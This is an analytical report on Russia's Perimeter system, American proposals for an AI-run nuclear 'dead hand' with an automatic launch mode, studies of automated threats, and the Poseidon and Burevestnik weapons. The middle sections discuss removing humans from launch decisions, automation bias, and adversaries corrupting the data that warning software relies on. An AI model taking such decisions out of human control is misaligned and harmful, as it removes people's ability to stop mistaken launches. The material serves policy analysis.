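In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, alluded to Perimeter during a public quarrel with President Trump over the war in Ukraine. He wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move to "appropriate regions", without saying whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin played down the exchange and urged caution in talking about nuclear weapons.

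Medvedev offered no information about the system, so his message is evidence only that a Russian official thought its name would frighten Americans. American missile submarines can already reach Russia from their normal patrol areas, so moving two submarines probably made little military difference. The exchange shows that publicity about Perimeter can do harm as well as good. Yarynich wanted an adversary to know about the system so that it would not attack in a crisis, but Medvedev used it as a taunt and received a military threat in reply.

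Claims that Perimeter now uses AI have even less support. Yesin did not mention AI, and no public evidence shows that Russia has added it. The system Yarynich and Hoffman describe does not need AI, because instruments can detect a nuclear explosion or a dead communications line using fixed rules. AI would matter more if Russia wanted a machine, instead of the officers, to decide whether these signals meant that an attacker had destroyed the government. Some American analysts have proposed using AI for a similar purpose in a US system.

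## Proposals for an AI-enabled American dead hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who had designed courses on nuclear command for the US Air Force, suggested in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need a machine able to order nuclear retaliation. They worried mainly that new weapons would leave a president too little time to respond to an attack.

### Shrinking attack times and four ways to respond

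Lowther and McGiffin call this problem attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin expected newer Russian weapons to cut it further or to hide the attack until its last minutes. They quote a RAND engineer who thought a hypersonic cruise missile, flying at about five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. Other cruise missiles fly low along winding routes that radar covers poorly, and a Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container. Russia could use such weapons against the American command system before the main attack arrived.

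They compared four responses. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack and then retaliate, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. This would require radically changing a modernisation plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. The country would also have to accept many deaths, possibly including its leaders', before it responded.

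The United States could adopt preemption, gathering better intelligence on enemy preparations and firing first when an attack seemed imminent. Lowther and McGiffin thought this contrary to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society. Or it could put missiles close to Russia and China, so that their leaders also had only minutes to respond, and hope that the shared danger led to arms control, as it had with the 1987 treaty that eliminated Pershing missiles. If even one nuclear power, such as China, refused to negotiate, the result would be a race for the ability to strike first.

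Their fourth option was an AI-based command system. The president would decide in advance how to respond to particular kinds of attack. Software would combine sensor data, determine whether an attack was under way, choose the response approved for that kind of attack, and direct the forces to carry it out.

The proposed system would go further than Perimeter, which acts only after nuclear explosions. In *Strangelove redux*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Field (2019) points out that it would not necessarily wait for a detonation. It would therefore combine a dead hand with launch on warning, and a false alarm that could never trigger Perimeter might trigger the new system.

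The two men were less confident than their title suggested. They conceded that nobody can learn nuclear war through repeated play, the way a program can master the board game Go. They thought AI was best suited to helping people detect an attack and find the matching planned response, which would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree". They wrote that their main concern was the lack of time, whichever option the United States chose.

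### Manual and automatic modes

Most of the reaction was hostile. In his reply that October, *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) said he and his co-author had chosen a provocative title to draw attention to a neglected subject, and that critics had misrepresented the article's argument. He worried that both the everyday command network and the smaller network meant to survive an attack might fail before a president finished deciding. He expected the usual order of detecting, deciding and directing to change so that the decision came first. He also thought critics were asking AI to be perfect when people make mistakes under stress. He argued that several layers of checks had prevented a nuclear disaster so far, and that an AI system would need them too.

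The two men gave more detail five years after the original article, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. In peacetime, a newly elected president would sit down with advisers and choose a response to each of a range of possible first strikes. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster than the present one and show the president the option closest to the one chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would select the prepared response that best fits the attack and authorise it itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the switch.

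| Arrangement | What triggers a launch decision | Last human decision |
|---|---|---|
| Present American system | Satellites and radars report missiles | The president decides after the warning |
| Proposed system, manual mode | Software reports an attack and suggests a response | The president decides after the warning |
| Proposed system, automatic mode | Software reports an attack | The president decides beforehand, by choosing the responses and switching the mode on |
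| Perimeter, by most accounts | Explosions occur and contact with leaders fails | Duty officers decide after the explosions |

Lowther and McGiffin say they oppose using general AI for a dead hand. They would use separate programs for narrow tasks, such as judging whether a heat signature comes from a long-range missile. Several programs of different design would do each task, and the system would pass on the result only if they all agreed. Otherwise, a person would have to step in.

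That rule makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it also weakens the guarantee of retaliation. If three programs each recognised 95 percent of real attacks and erred independently, all three would recognise only about 86 percent. In the other 14 percent, the decision would pass to people who had already lost some of the few minutes they had to respond, and after a decapitation attack there might be nobody available to make it.

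Matching an attack to the closest rehearsed scenario is also risky. If an attacker that had already disabled most American forces launched only a few missiles, the software might classify this as a small attack and choose a small response.

The peacetime planning sessions are the most useful part of the later proposal, and they would help under the present system too because they do not depend on automation. According to Lowther and McGiffin, presidents do not take part in the exercises that the rest of the command system holds regularly, so a president would face the decision for the first time during a real attack.

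### Whether faster retaliation is necessary

In *Whither Skynet*, Luke O'Brien (2019), an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, rejects the premise that new Russian weapons have changed the strategic balance. He notes that a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so a president would know less about where it was going but would have more time to respond. He concedes that cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but dozens of submarines could have carried them in the Cold War. The United States reduced that danger by spreading its leaders over several fixed and mobile sites.

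O'Brien only briefly mentions missile submarines, some of which are always at sea and could carry letters of last resort, as British submarines do. Horowitz made the fuller argument to Field, saying that a state with a secure second strike can tolerate some loss of warning time because it can always retaliate later.

Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike comes only after many Americans have died. But a faster launch would not stop the warheads already in flight. Besides saving the silo missiles, it could at best destroy some Russian weapons still on the ground. A rival that expected only the submarines to survive would already face a ruinous response. The main benefit of speed would have to be making a rival less likely to attack.

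The case for the proposal is stronger on the problem of getting a launch order to the submarines. O'Brien's letters would solve that problem without AI, but a submarine commander would have to judge whether the government still existed. He also suggests mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, which would give the president more time to decide. Like any plan to wait, these measures depend on submarines staying hidden.

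Like launch on warning, the automatic mode could not react to a missile that no sensor had detected. To respond to stealthy cruise missiles, it would need instruments that detect explosions, like Perimeter's, but it would then launch too late to save the missiles in silos near the first targets.

### Software with no real attack to learn from

Another problem, Horowitz told Field, is that an early-warning program would have to learn entirely from simulated data. Developers usually train AI systems on large sets of examples, and no country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles.

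Lowther and McGiffin later replied that existing warning systems collect plenty of data for training programs on narrow tasks. This is true of some tasks. Countries test missiles regularly, so a program can learn from real launches what a rising missile looks like. But it cannot learn from tests what a disarming attack would look like after months of cyber intrusion and a week of fighting in Europe. In automatic mode, the software would have to decide whether launches in such a crisis were an attack and, if so, what kind.

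O'Brien also expects a rival to try to mislead the software by feeding false information to American sensors well before a crisis. Once fighting began, the rival might attack the satellites and communication links, some of which also serve conventional forces. He points out that a Go program always has an accurate record of the board, whereas a nuclear command system could not be sure that what it detected was real. He also asks how software designed to ignore strange or missing data would do better than the people it replaced.

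Requiring several programs to agree would help against faults that affect only one of them. It would help less if they had all been trained on the same simulations or if an intruder had corrupted data they all used. Programs relying on one corrupted feed would lack the kind of independent data that exposed the false alarm of 1979.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) distinguishes programs that follow fixed rules, as Perimeter's do, from machine learning programs, which infer their own rules from examples. Engineers can read through fixed rules and find mistakes. It is much harder to see why a trained program reached a conclusion, so an error could go unnoticed until it affected a real decision.

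### Why a machine's threat might be more believable

Automation might deter an attack even if it saved no time. If Russia destroyed the American silos but spared the cities, a president who still had submarines might hold back, because retaliating would lead Russia to destroy the cities as well. An attacker could count on that restraint from a president, but not from a machine programmed to retaliate regardless of the consequences.

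This reasoning goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how a state can threaten something that would be irrational to carry out. Part of his answer was that the state can give up some control of the outcome. In his example, two climbers are tied together on a mountain. Neither would believe the other's threat to jump, but one could move closer to the edge, where both might fall by accident, until the other gave in. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance".

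Even a small risk of nuclear retaliation can deter an invasion. Suppose an invader would gain 10 from a conquest, or lose 490 if the response were nuclear. The conquest stops being worthwhile once the chance of a nuclear response exceeds 2 percent, because 2 percent of 490 equals 98 percent of 10. This invented example shows why a state might gain from raising the chance of a disaster it does not want.

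Schelling also discussed the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to nuclear automation. A state that predelegates launch authority, threatens publicly or puts its forces on high alert raises the risk of war, but someone still has to choose to launch, and an automated system removes more of that choice.

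A commitment to automatic retaliation deters a rival only if the rival can see that it is real. Lowther and McGiffin would let the president switch the system back to manual, and a rival might expect that to happen at the last moment. Removing the switch would make the threat more believable, but nobody could then stop a mistaken launch. Proving that the system existed would also be difficult, because no government would show a rival its launch software and risk revealing a weakness. A government might also claim to have such a system without building one, which could deter rivals without the risk of a mistaken launch.

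### Testing the idea on British citizens and members of Parliament

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, humans would decide whether to launch, while in the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO attack.

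In the first study, in September 2023, each of 800 participants read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average than the other group did, and the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake more than 13 points higher. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

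The automated version was strongly worded, since it told people that a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence in a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

The participants in the third study, in October 2024, were 117 members of the British Parliament, who each read both versions in random order. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, reports the full results.

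| Members' judgement | Threat under human control | Automated threat |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Average opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Average estimated chance of a mistaken launch | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Only the middle difference was statistically significant. Support for crossing the red line was about nine percentage points lower when the threat was automated, or roughly ten members out of 117. The members did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they were more cautious because they felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer. The members may also have thought it would be easier to explain to voters why they had backed down.

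Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) summarise the work in an August article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, and call the changes of 9 to 13 points meaningful but modest. The real effect could well be smaller, because a real government would have to judge whether a rival was bluffing. In every version, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was switched on.

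The experiment is only indirect evidence for an American dead hand. It tested a threat by an invader who wanted NATO to stay out of a war, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. Most scholars already find threats to retaliate against such an attack believable, so automation has less to add. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that states without a secure second strike might gain more, but they did not test this.

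They advise NATO countries not to automate launch decisions, because the risk of malfunction, hacking and misplaced trust is too great. They recommend strengthening second-strike forces instead, which would protect a country from automated threats and give it less reason to make them.

### Rules on human control

American policy is that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the United States would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 includes a statement of policy, quoted by Hays, that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of such a decision.

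Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode could fit these rules, since the president would still choose a response after the warning. The automatic mode would conflict with them, because no person would act when the system carried out a response the president had approved months earlier. Congress could change the statement of policy by passing another law.

Britain, France and the United States pledged in a 2022 paper to maintain human control over nuclear decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, notes that the 2022 paper does not mention AI. He also found that a draft of an American declaration on military AI contained a similar promise about nuclear weapons, which the final version left out.

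In November 2024 President Biden and China's President Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding is not binding. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still described it as informal, and called for a binding treaty that would include more nuclear states and that each signatory would also write into its own law. They conceded that checking compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible. Russia has made no public commitment of this kind, although it is the only country known to have built anything close to an automated launch system.

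On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution demanding that states maintain "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters, so the resolution mainly shows that the states with nuclear weapons were unwilling to let other states set rules for them.

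The resolution's demand, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), also does not specify when a person must exercise control. A government with an automatic system could claim to comply because its leader had chosen the responses and could switch the system off. The American phrase about positive human actions in execution would make that claim much harder to defend.

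### AI that informs the decision

These rules allow AI to help with warning, and there are good reasons to use it there. O'Brien gives an example from 1962. American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and others of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect them until January 1963, after the missile crisis. During the crisis, American military leaders planned to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that nuclear warheads were already there. Software that matched the photographs in time could have warned them without having any role in the decision itself.

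But a person who makes the final decision may still depend on the software. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning unless other evidence supported it. In simulations they trusted it anyway, and later told the researchers they had seen supporting evidence when there was none. This excessive trust in machines is called automation bias. A president with seven minutes to decide, and a screen that showed both an attack and the response chosen in peacetime, would have little chance to resist it. The manual mode would formally keep the president in charge, but in practice it might work almost like the automatic mode.

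Shanahan thinks this indirect influence deserves more attention than automated launch, which is relatively easy to ban. He wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. That is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony earlier that year about opportunities to bring AI into the "nuclear systems architecture". Shanahan is more persuasive about the systems around nuclear command. Satellites, intelligence reports and conventional weapons networks all affect how a leader understands a crisis, and AI in any of them could introduce an error that nobody recognised as coming from a machine.

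He recommends that officials disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in assessments that support nuclear decisions. This would be difficult because so many networks outside nuclear command supply it with information. Officials would have to trace the AI in all of them before a crisis, because nobody could do it in the minutes between a warning and a launch.

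## The Poseidon nuclear torpedo

Perimeter and the proposed American dead hand protect the launch order, but a missile fired on that order still has to get past any defences. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that avoids missile defences by staying underwater. It is about 20 metres long and powered by a small nuclear reactor. A submarine would release it thousands of kilometres from its target, and it would travel the rest of the way on its own.

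### Why Russia built it

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to small defences against long-range missiles, so each could count on its retaliation getting through. The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the treaty, and left in June 2002. In a speech on March 1, 2018, reprinted in RFE/RL's *Putin's 'State Of The Nation' Speech*, President Putin presented Poseidon, then unnamed, as part of Russia's response. He said that if American defences kept growing and Russia did nothing, "all of our missiles could simply be intercepted". Those defences mainly target weapons that follow a ballistic path, like a thrown stone, so Russia had begun to develop weapons that do not.

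Russia also feared that the United States could destroy much of its arsenal with precise, long-range conventional missiles and then intercept whatever Russia fired back, according to *Russia's Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse* (Starchak, 2026). Many Russian and American experts thought the defences could never do this. In 2018 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles. If a first strike had left Russia with 80 warheads and every interceptor had hit, 36 would still have arrived. Putin's argument, however, was about what the defences might be able to do in the future.

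The idea is also older than the dispute. According to the Polish defence site Portal Obronny, Soviet engineers worked on a giant nuclear torpedo, the T-15, from 1949 to 1955 and stopped after the navy criticised it. *俄军“波塞冬”核动力无人潜航器试验推进 “哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇已出海测试* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese version of an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, traces preliminary work on the present weapon to the late 1980s or early 1990s. The end of the treaty therefore probably revived an old project and gave Russia a public justification for it.

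Missile defence became a bigger issue again in January 2025, when President Trump ordered a shield for the whole United States, later named Golden Dome. It is supposed to stop ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, partly with interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile while its engines were still burning. Russia and China called the project deeply destabilising in a joint statement that May. Russia began work on the first submarine designed to carry Poseidon in 2014, well before Golden Dome, but the shield gives it a stronger reason to finish the torpedo. If the shield worked, warheads that came by sea might be the only ones to arrive, and the United States would have to pay for a separate defence of its ports.

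Poseidon is also outside the arms control treaties. Russia's Foreign Ministry has said that its agreements with the United States do not require it to give notice of Poseidon tests, and Starchak thinks the lack of notice could keep American forces on constant alert. Russia describes Poseidon as protection, but Starchak reports that some American experts now want to resume nuclear testing and expand US nuclear forces in response.

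### Claims and estimates

Nobody outside Russia has published measurements of Poseidon. Most figures come from Russian officials, Russian media or a diagram shown in a Russian television report in November 2015. *Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear Autonomous Torpedo demystified*, from the naval analysis site Covert Shores, assesses which figures are plausible.

| Feature | Russian officials and media | Outside estimates |
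|---|---|---|
| Size | About 20 m long and 1.8 m wide, up to 100 tonnes | Up to 24 m long, 1.6 to 2 m wide |
| Reactor | A hundred times smaller than a submarine's, but more powerful | 15 megawatts, far less than a submarine's |
| Speed | Several times faster than submarines and torpedoes (2018); 60 to 70 knots (2026) | About 70 knots, or 130 km/h |
| Depth | More than 1,000 m | About 1,000 m |
| Range | Intercontinental | About 10,000 km, perhaps unlimited |
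| Warhead | 100 megatons in early reports, 2 megatons in later ones | About 2 megatons, possibly adjustable |

Outside estimates of depth and range mostly repeat the Russian figures, so they confirm little. Speed is easier to check, because the power needed to push an object through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) reported a speed of 100 knots, which would take almost three times as much power as 70 knots. Covert Shores considers 100 knots too fast.

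Russia's Shkval torpedo is faster than Poseidon, contrary to Putin's claim that Poseidon is faster than the most advanced torpedoes. The Shkval, a Soviet-designed rocket torpedo, reaches 200 knots by travelling inside a bubble of gas, according to a technical brief from the Hertie School in Berlin. It runs out of fuel after a few kilometres, so Poseidon is still unusual in combining high speed with great range.

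Early reports of a 100-megaton yield also mentioned a layer of cobalt that would increase the radioactive fallout. Covert Shores calls this speculation, and Naval News' *Russia's New 'Poseidon' Super-Weapon* describes both claims as unreliable. A yield of 2 megatons would still be about 133 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

### Testing the tsunami claim

Portal Obronny reports a claim that one 2-megaton Poseidon would raise a radioactive wave up to 500 metres high and destroy everything for more than 5 kilometres from the shoreline. The warhead has too little energy to do this. A wave 500 metres from trough to crest carries about 300 million joules per square metre of sea. Two megatons is about 8.4 million billion joules, so even if all of it went into one wave, the wave would cover only 27 square kilometres. A wave this tall would break unless it was at least 3.5 kilometres long, so it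 could be no more than about 8 kilometres wide.

Only a small part of the explosion's energy would reach the coast as a wave. PBH Network's *This Russian "Doomsday Machine" Is Reportedly Able To Trigger 300 Foot Waves* cites Greg Spriggs, a weapons physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. He thought a 50-megaton bomb could possibly cause a tsunami that would hit the coast with the energy of a 650-kiloton blast, or 1.3 percent of the total. If the same share of a 2-megaton blast reached the coast, it would be enough for a 500-metre wave about 100 metres wide.

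An American test at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 gives a more realistic idea of the danger. The Navy exploded a bomb of about 23 kilotons under the lagoon. The waves were about 29 metres high 300 metres away, but less than 3 metres high at just under 4 kilometres. A wave's energy rises with the square of its height, so a 2-megaton bomb, 87 times as powerful, might raise waves about nine times as high. They would be roughly 25 metres high at 4 kilometres, enough to wreck a harbour, and 2.5 metres high at 40 kilometres.

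Waves from an explosion start at one point and fade as they spread out, while tsunamis from earthquakes travel much further because the sea floor moves over a very large area. *Air-burst Generated Tsunamis* (2017) found in simulations of huge explosions in the air above deep ocean that the waves were more than 10 metres high close to the blast, but shrank rapidly and grew again only in shallow water near the shore. An underwater explosion would push the sea more directly, so this is only a rough comparison.

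The radioactivity is a more serious threat than the wave. The Bikini explosion drenched the target ships with contaminated water, and the Navy could not clean most of them. A Poseidon that exploded in a harbour could make the port unusable for a long time, and the blast would destroy much of it. Covert Shores points out that a nuclear warhead can destroy a coastal target without a tsunami.

### From submarine to coast

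The carrier submarine would carry up to six Poseidons. According to Asia Times, they would sit in flooded hangars along its sides. After an authorised order, a booster would push the weapon away from the submarine and its reactor would start. Poseidon would then dive and head for its target. Satellite navigation signals do not penetrate deep water, so it would have to navigate with its own instruments. Their errors would grow with distance unless Poseidon could correct them by matching the seabed to a map.

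Poseidon would take just over three days to travel 10,000 kilometres at 70 knots, or about 11 days at 20 knots, while a missile could cover the distance in about half an hour. The delay hardly matters for retaliation against a port, which can't move, but it would make Poseidon much less useful for destroying a rival's missiles before they could be launched. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) describes Poseidon as a second-strike weapon for use after the first exchange of warheads.

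But an attacker could also send Poseidon slowly before a war, and missile-warning satellites would not detect it. William Alberque, a former NATO and US arms control official, told the Telegraph that Poseidon's targets might include American, British or French nuclear submarine bases, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το «υποβρύχιο της Αποκάλυψης» βγήκε στη θάλασσα*. These countries could therefore see the weapon as a threat to their own second strike as well as a protection for Russia's.

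Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, suggests that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean until it received a signal to start, which he says would make it almost impossible to find (Lenta.ru, *Российский ядерный «Посейдон» подежурит где-то в океане*, 2026). The design may not allow this. Covert Shores notes that the 2015 diagram shows no system for controlling buoyancy. Without one, a weapon heavier than water would sink once it stopped, and most of the ocean is far deeper than 1,000 metres. Naval News adds that Russia would be unlikely to build such expensive submarines to carry Poseidon in sealed tubes if it intended to leave it underwater like a mine.

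### What it does not solve

Missile defences cannot stop Poseidon, because their radars and interceptors work in air and space. But a rival could look for the weapons or attack the command system, and Poseidon may be easier to find than Russia's missiles.

The submarines are easiest to find in port. Severodvinsk in the Russian Arctic has a special facility for the weapon, and Russia is building another for its Pacific Fleet, so an attacker would have few places to watch. Bloggers reported the first voyage of the carrier submarine *Khabarovsk* in August 2026 before the shipyard announced it. At sea, NATO submarines could try to follow each carrier and sink it before it fired. *Countering Russian Poseidon Torpedo* describes this as difficult because Russian submarines are getting quieter and NATO has too few of its own. Better sensors, perhaps developed with AI, could make it easier.

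After launch, Poseidon would be easier to hear the faster it moved. Its reactor might also leave a trace of heat, although nobody outside Russia knows how strong it would be. Boltenkov says only a few types of torpedo could catch Poseidon, and only with great luck, but defenders could intercept it from ahead instead. If sensors picked up its sound 1,000 kilometres from the coast, defenders would have more than seven hours to place weapons in its path.

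Those weapons would have to work at great depth. Asia Times reports that the US Navy has had no long-range weapon of this kind since it retired Subroc, a missile that carried a nuclear depth charge up to 55 kilometres, and cancelled its successor. But Poseidon would lose the protection of depth near the coast. Off much of the American Atlantic coast, the water is less than 200 metres deep for more than 100 kilometres, so even at full speed Poseidon would spend most of an hour in shallow water.

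Seawater also blocks nearly all radio signals. Very low frequencies reach only the upper tens of metres, so Poseidon could not receive an ordinary radio message at its working depth. It would have to rise towards the surface or trail an antenna, and either could help a rival find it. If it could not receive messages, a ceasefire on the second day of a war would not stop it from exploding on the third. But if it could receive them, a rival might try to send a false order to stop. Strong encryption would make that harder, unless the rival had stolen the codes. Russia has not said whether anyone can recall the weapon. A Poseidon that broke down on the way would leave a reactor and a warhead on the seabed.

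Thomas Siu suggested in a 2022 article, cited by Asia Times, that after a nuclear attack on Russia, Perimeter could order Poseidons already on patrol to attack American ports. This is speculation, and no Russian official has described such a connection. Perimeter's command rockets broadcast by radio for about half an hour, so a Poseidon at depth would probably miss the message. A submarine near the surface might receive it, but its crew would then presumably have to launch the weapon, and could refuse.

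### The record to late 2026

In 2007, when it could afford few submarines, Russia built the *Sarov* to test the weapon. The Pentagon listed Poseidon among Russia's nuclear delivery systems in February 2018, a month before Putin's speech. Covert Shores cites both facts as evidence that Poseidon is not a bluff. They make it very likely that the programme is real, but they do not show that the weapon works as Putin described it.

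The most important known test took place on October 28, 2025. Putin announced the next day that Poseidon had left a submarine with its booster and then run on its reactor for the first time. *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo* (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025) quotes him as saying that it ran on the reactor "for a certain duration". ClickOrlando's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully* (2025) notes that he did not say where the test took place. He also gave no speed, depth or distance. This is weak evidence that Poseidon could run for three days without a crew, as it would have to.

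Russia launched the *Khabarovsk* on November 1, 2025, five years after it was supposed to enter service. On May 12, 2026, after a test of the Sarmat missile, Putin said work on Poseidon was in its final stage, according to the Russian broadcaster TVC. On July 26 he repeated this and said the torpedo would soon begin combat duty. The *Khabarovsk* began sea trials in the White Sea on August 17. According to El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine*, it still needed to finish them and gain the navy's acceptance in late 2026.

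The Russian experts in the *Izvestia* article expect the submarine to reach the navy within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030. They think Russia will need at least one submarine carrying Poseidon at sea at all times. The *Belgorod*, an older submarine converted to carry Poseidon, has been in service since 2022, but the experts expect it to be busy with tests. Nilsen reports that Russia began building a second *Khabarovsk*-class submarine in 2025 and plans a third, which it may not have started. Britain uses four submarines to keep one at sea, so constant patrols would probably begin well after the first patrol.

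## The Burevestnik cruise missile and the Nyonoksa explosion

Burevestnik, which NATO calls Skyfall, is the other nuclear-powered weapon that President Putin presented in his March 2018 speech. It is a cruise missile, a pilotless jet aircraft that carries a warhead to its target at low altitude, and like Poseidon it is meant to get past American missile defences. Its reactor would fly over land and sea with very little shielding. In 2019, an accident that the United States links to the missile killed at least five people.

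### How a reactor can drive a jet engine

An ordinary turbojet draws in air, compresses it and heats it by burning kerosene. The hot air expands through a turbine, which drives the compressor, and leaves the engine faster than it entered, pushing the aircraft forward. In a nuclear turbojet, a reactor heats the air instead. The simplest design, a direct cycle, forces air through narrow channels in the nuclear fuel. An indirect cycle seals the fuel off from the air and uses another fluid, such as molten metal, to carry heat to the air. This releases much less radioactivity but requires heavy extra equipment.

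Russia has not published the Burevestnik's design, so two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reconstructed a plausible one from Russian publicity videos (Hecla and Kemp, 2026, *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*). They estimated that the missile is about 9.5 metres long, using objects of known size in the factory footage, such as a fire extinguisher and a pallet truck. They estimated its speed at 0.79 times the speed of sound, give or take 0.13, by tracking puffs of exhaust between video frames.

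That speed makes a ramjet, the engine many analysts had expected, very unlikely. A ramjet has no compressor and relies on its own speed to compress the air, so it works poorly below the speed of sound. A ramjet-powered Burevestnik would need a reactor producing more than 50 megawatts of heat, at three to five times the power density of any known air-cooled reactor. A turbojet would need only about 4.3 megawatts, from a core about 50 centimetres across. Hecla and Kemp think a direct cycle is most likely because an indirect one would be hard to fit in the missile, though they cannot rule out an indirect cycle.

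A 15-hour flight at 4.3 megawatts takes about 65 megawatt-hours of heat, which splitting about 3 grams of uranium would provide. The same heat would take more than 5 tonnes of kerosene, and Hecla and Kemp estimate that the whole missile weighs 3.3 tonnes. Fuel therefore would not limit the range, but other parts would, because radiation weakens metal and damages electronics, and lubricants run out. Hecla and Kemp expect the missile to last for tens to hundreds of hours. At 930 kilometres an hour, 100 hours would take it around the Earth twice.

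The United States once worked on a far more powerful nuclear-powered missile. Project Pluto, which began in 1957, developed a ramjet for a missile that would fly at treetop height at 3.5 times the speed of sound and drop several warheads on separate targets. Engineers tested its reactors in Nevada in 1961 and 1964. The last reactor ran for five minutes on a railway car and produced 513 megawatts, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). That is more than a hundred times the estimated power of Burevestnik's reactor.

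The US programme ended in 1964 without a flight. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* attributes the cancellation to unresolved environmental and safety concerns, while Hecla and Kemp say Congress saw no clear military purpose. Both explanations could be right, since by then the United States had ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour without a radioactive exhaust. The United States and the Soviet Union also flew reactors aboard bombers, but never connected them to the engines. If Russia's account of its October 2025 test is true, Burevestnik was the first aircraft to fly on nuclear power.

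### What the range is worth

An ordinary cruise missile uses more fuel when it flies low, where the air is dense, or takes an indirect route. The nuclear-powered Burevestnik could do both for its whole flight. The War Zone's *Here Is How Russia's Skyfall Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Actually Works* gives the example of a missile that takes off from the Arctic, stays up for many hours and attacks the United States from the south. When the missile flies low, the curve of the Earth also hides it from ground radar. CSIS estimates that a typical ground radar could detect it only once it was about 40 kilometres away, a little over two minutes before it arrived.

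Long endurance might also protect the missile from a disarming strike. Hecla and Kemp suggest that Russia could launch it early in a crisis, so that it would already be in the air when an attack landed, or use it for a delayed response after losing its leaders, much like a dead hand. They stress that both uses are speculative. An early launch would also be hard to undo because, unlike a bomber, Burevestnik is not known publicly to be able to land. A missile launched as a precaution might have to crash even if the crisis passed.

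Burevestnik's range does not make it hard to shoot down once defenders find it. It flies at about the speed of an airliner. Defenders have destroyed many cruise missiles flying at similar speeds over Ukraine, Israel and the Red Sea, and Hecla sees no reason why Burevestnik would be much harder to destroy. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons specialist at the Middlebury Institute, says NATO aircraft could intercept it, according to The Moscow Times' *What We Know About Russia's Latest Test of the Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* (2025). Infrared satellites might also detect its rocket boosters at launch.

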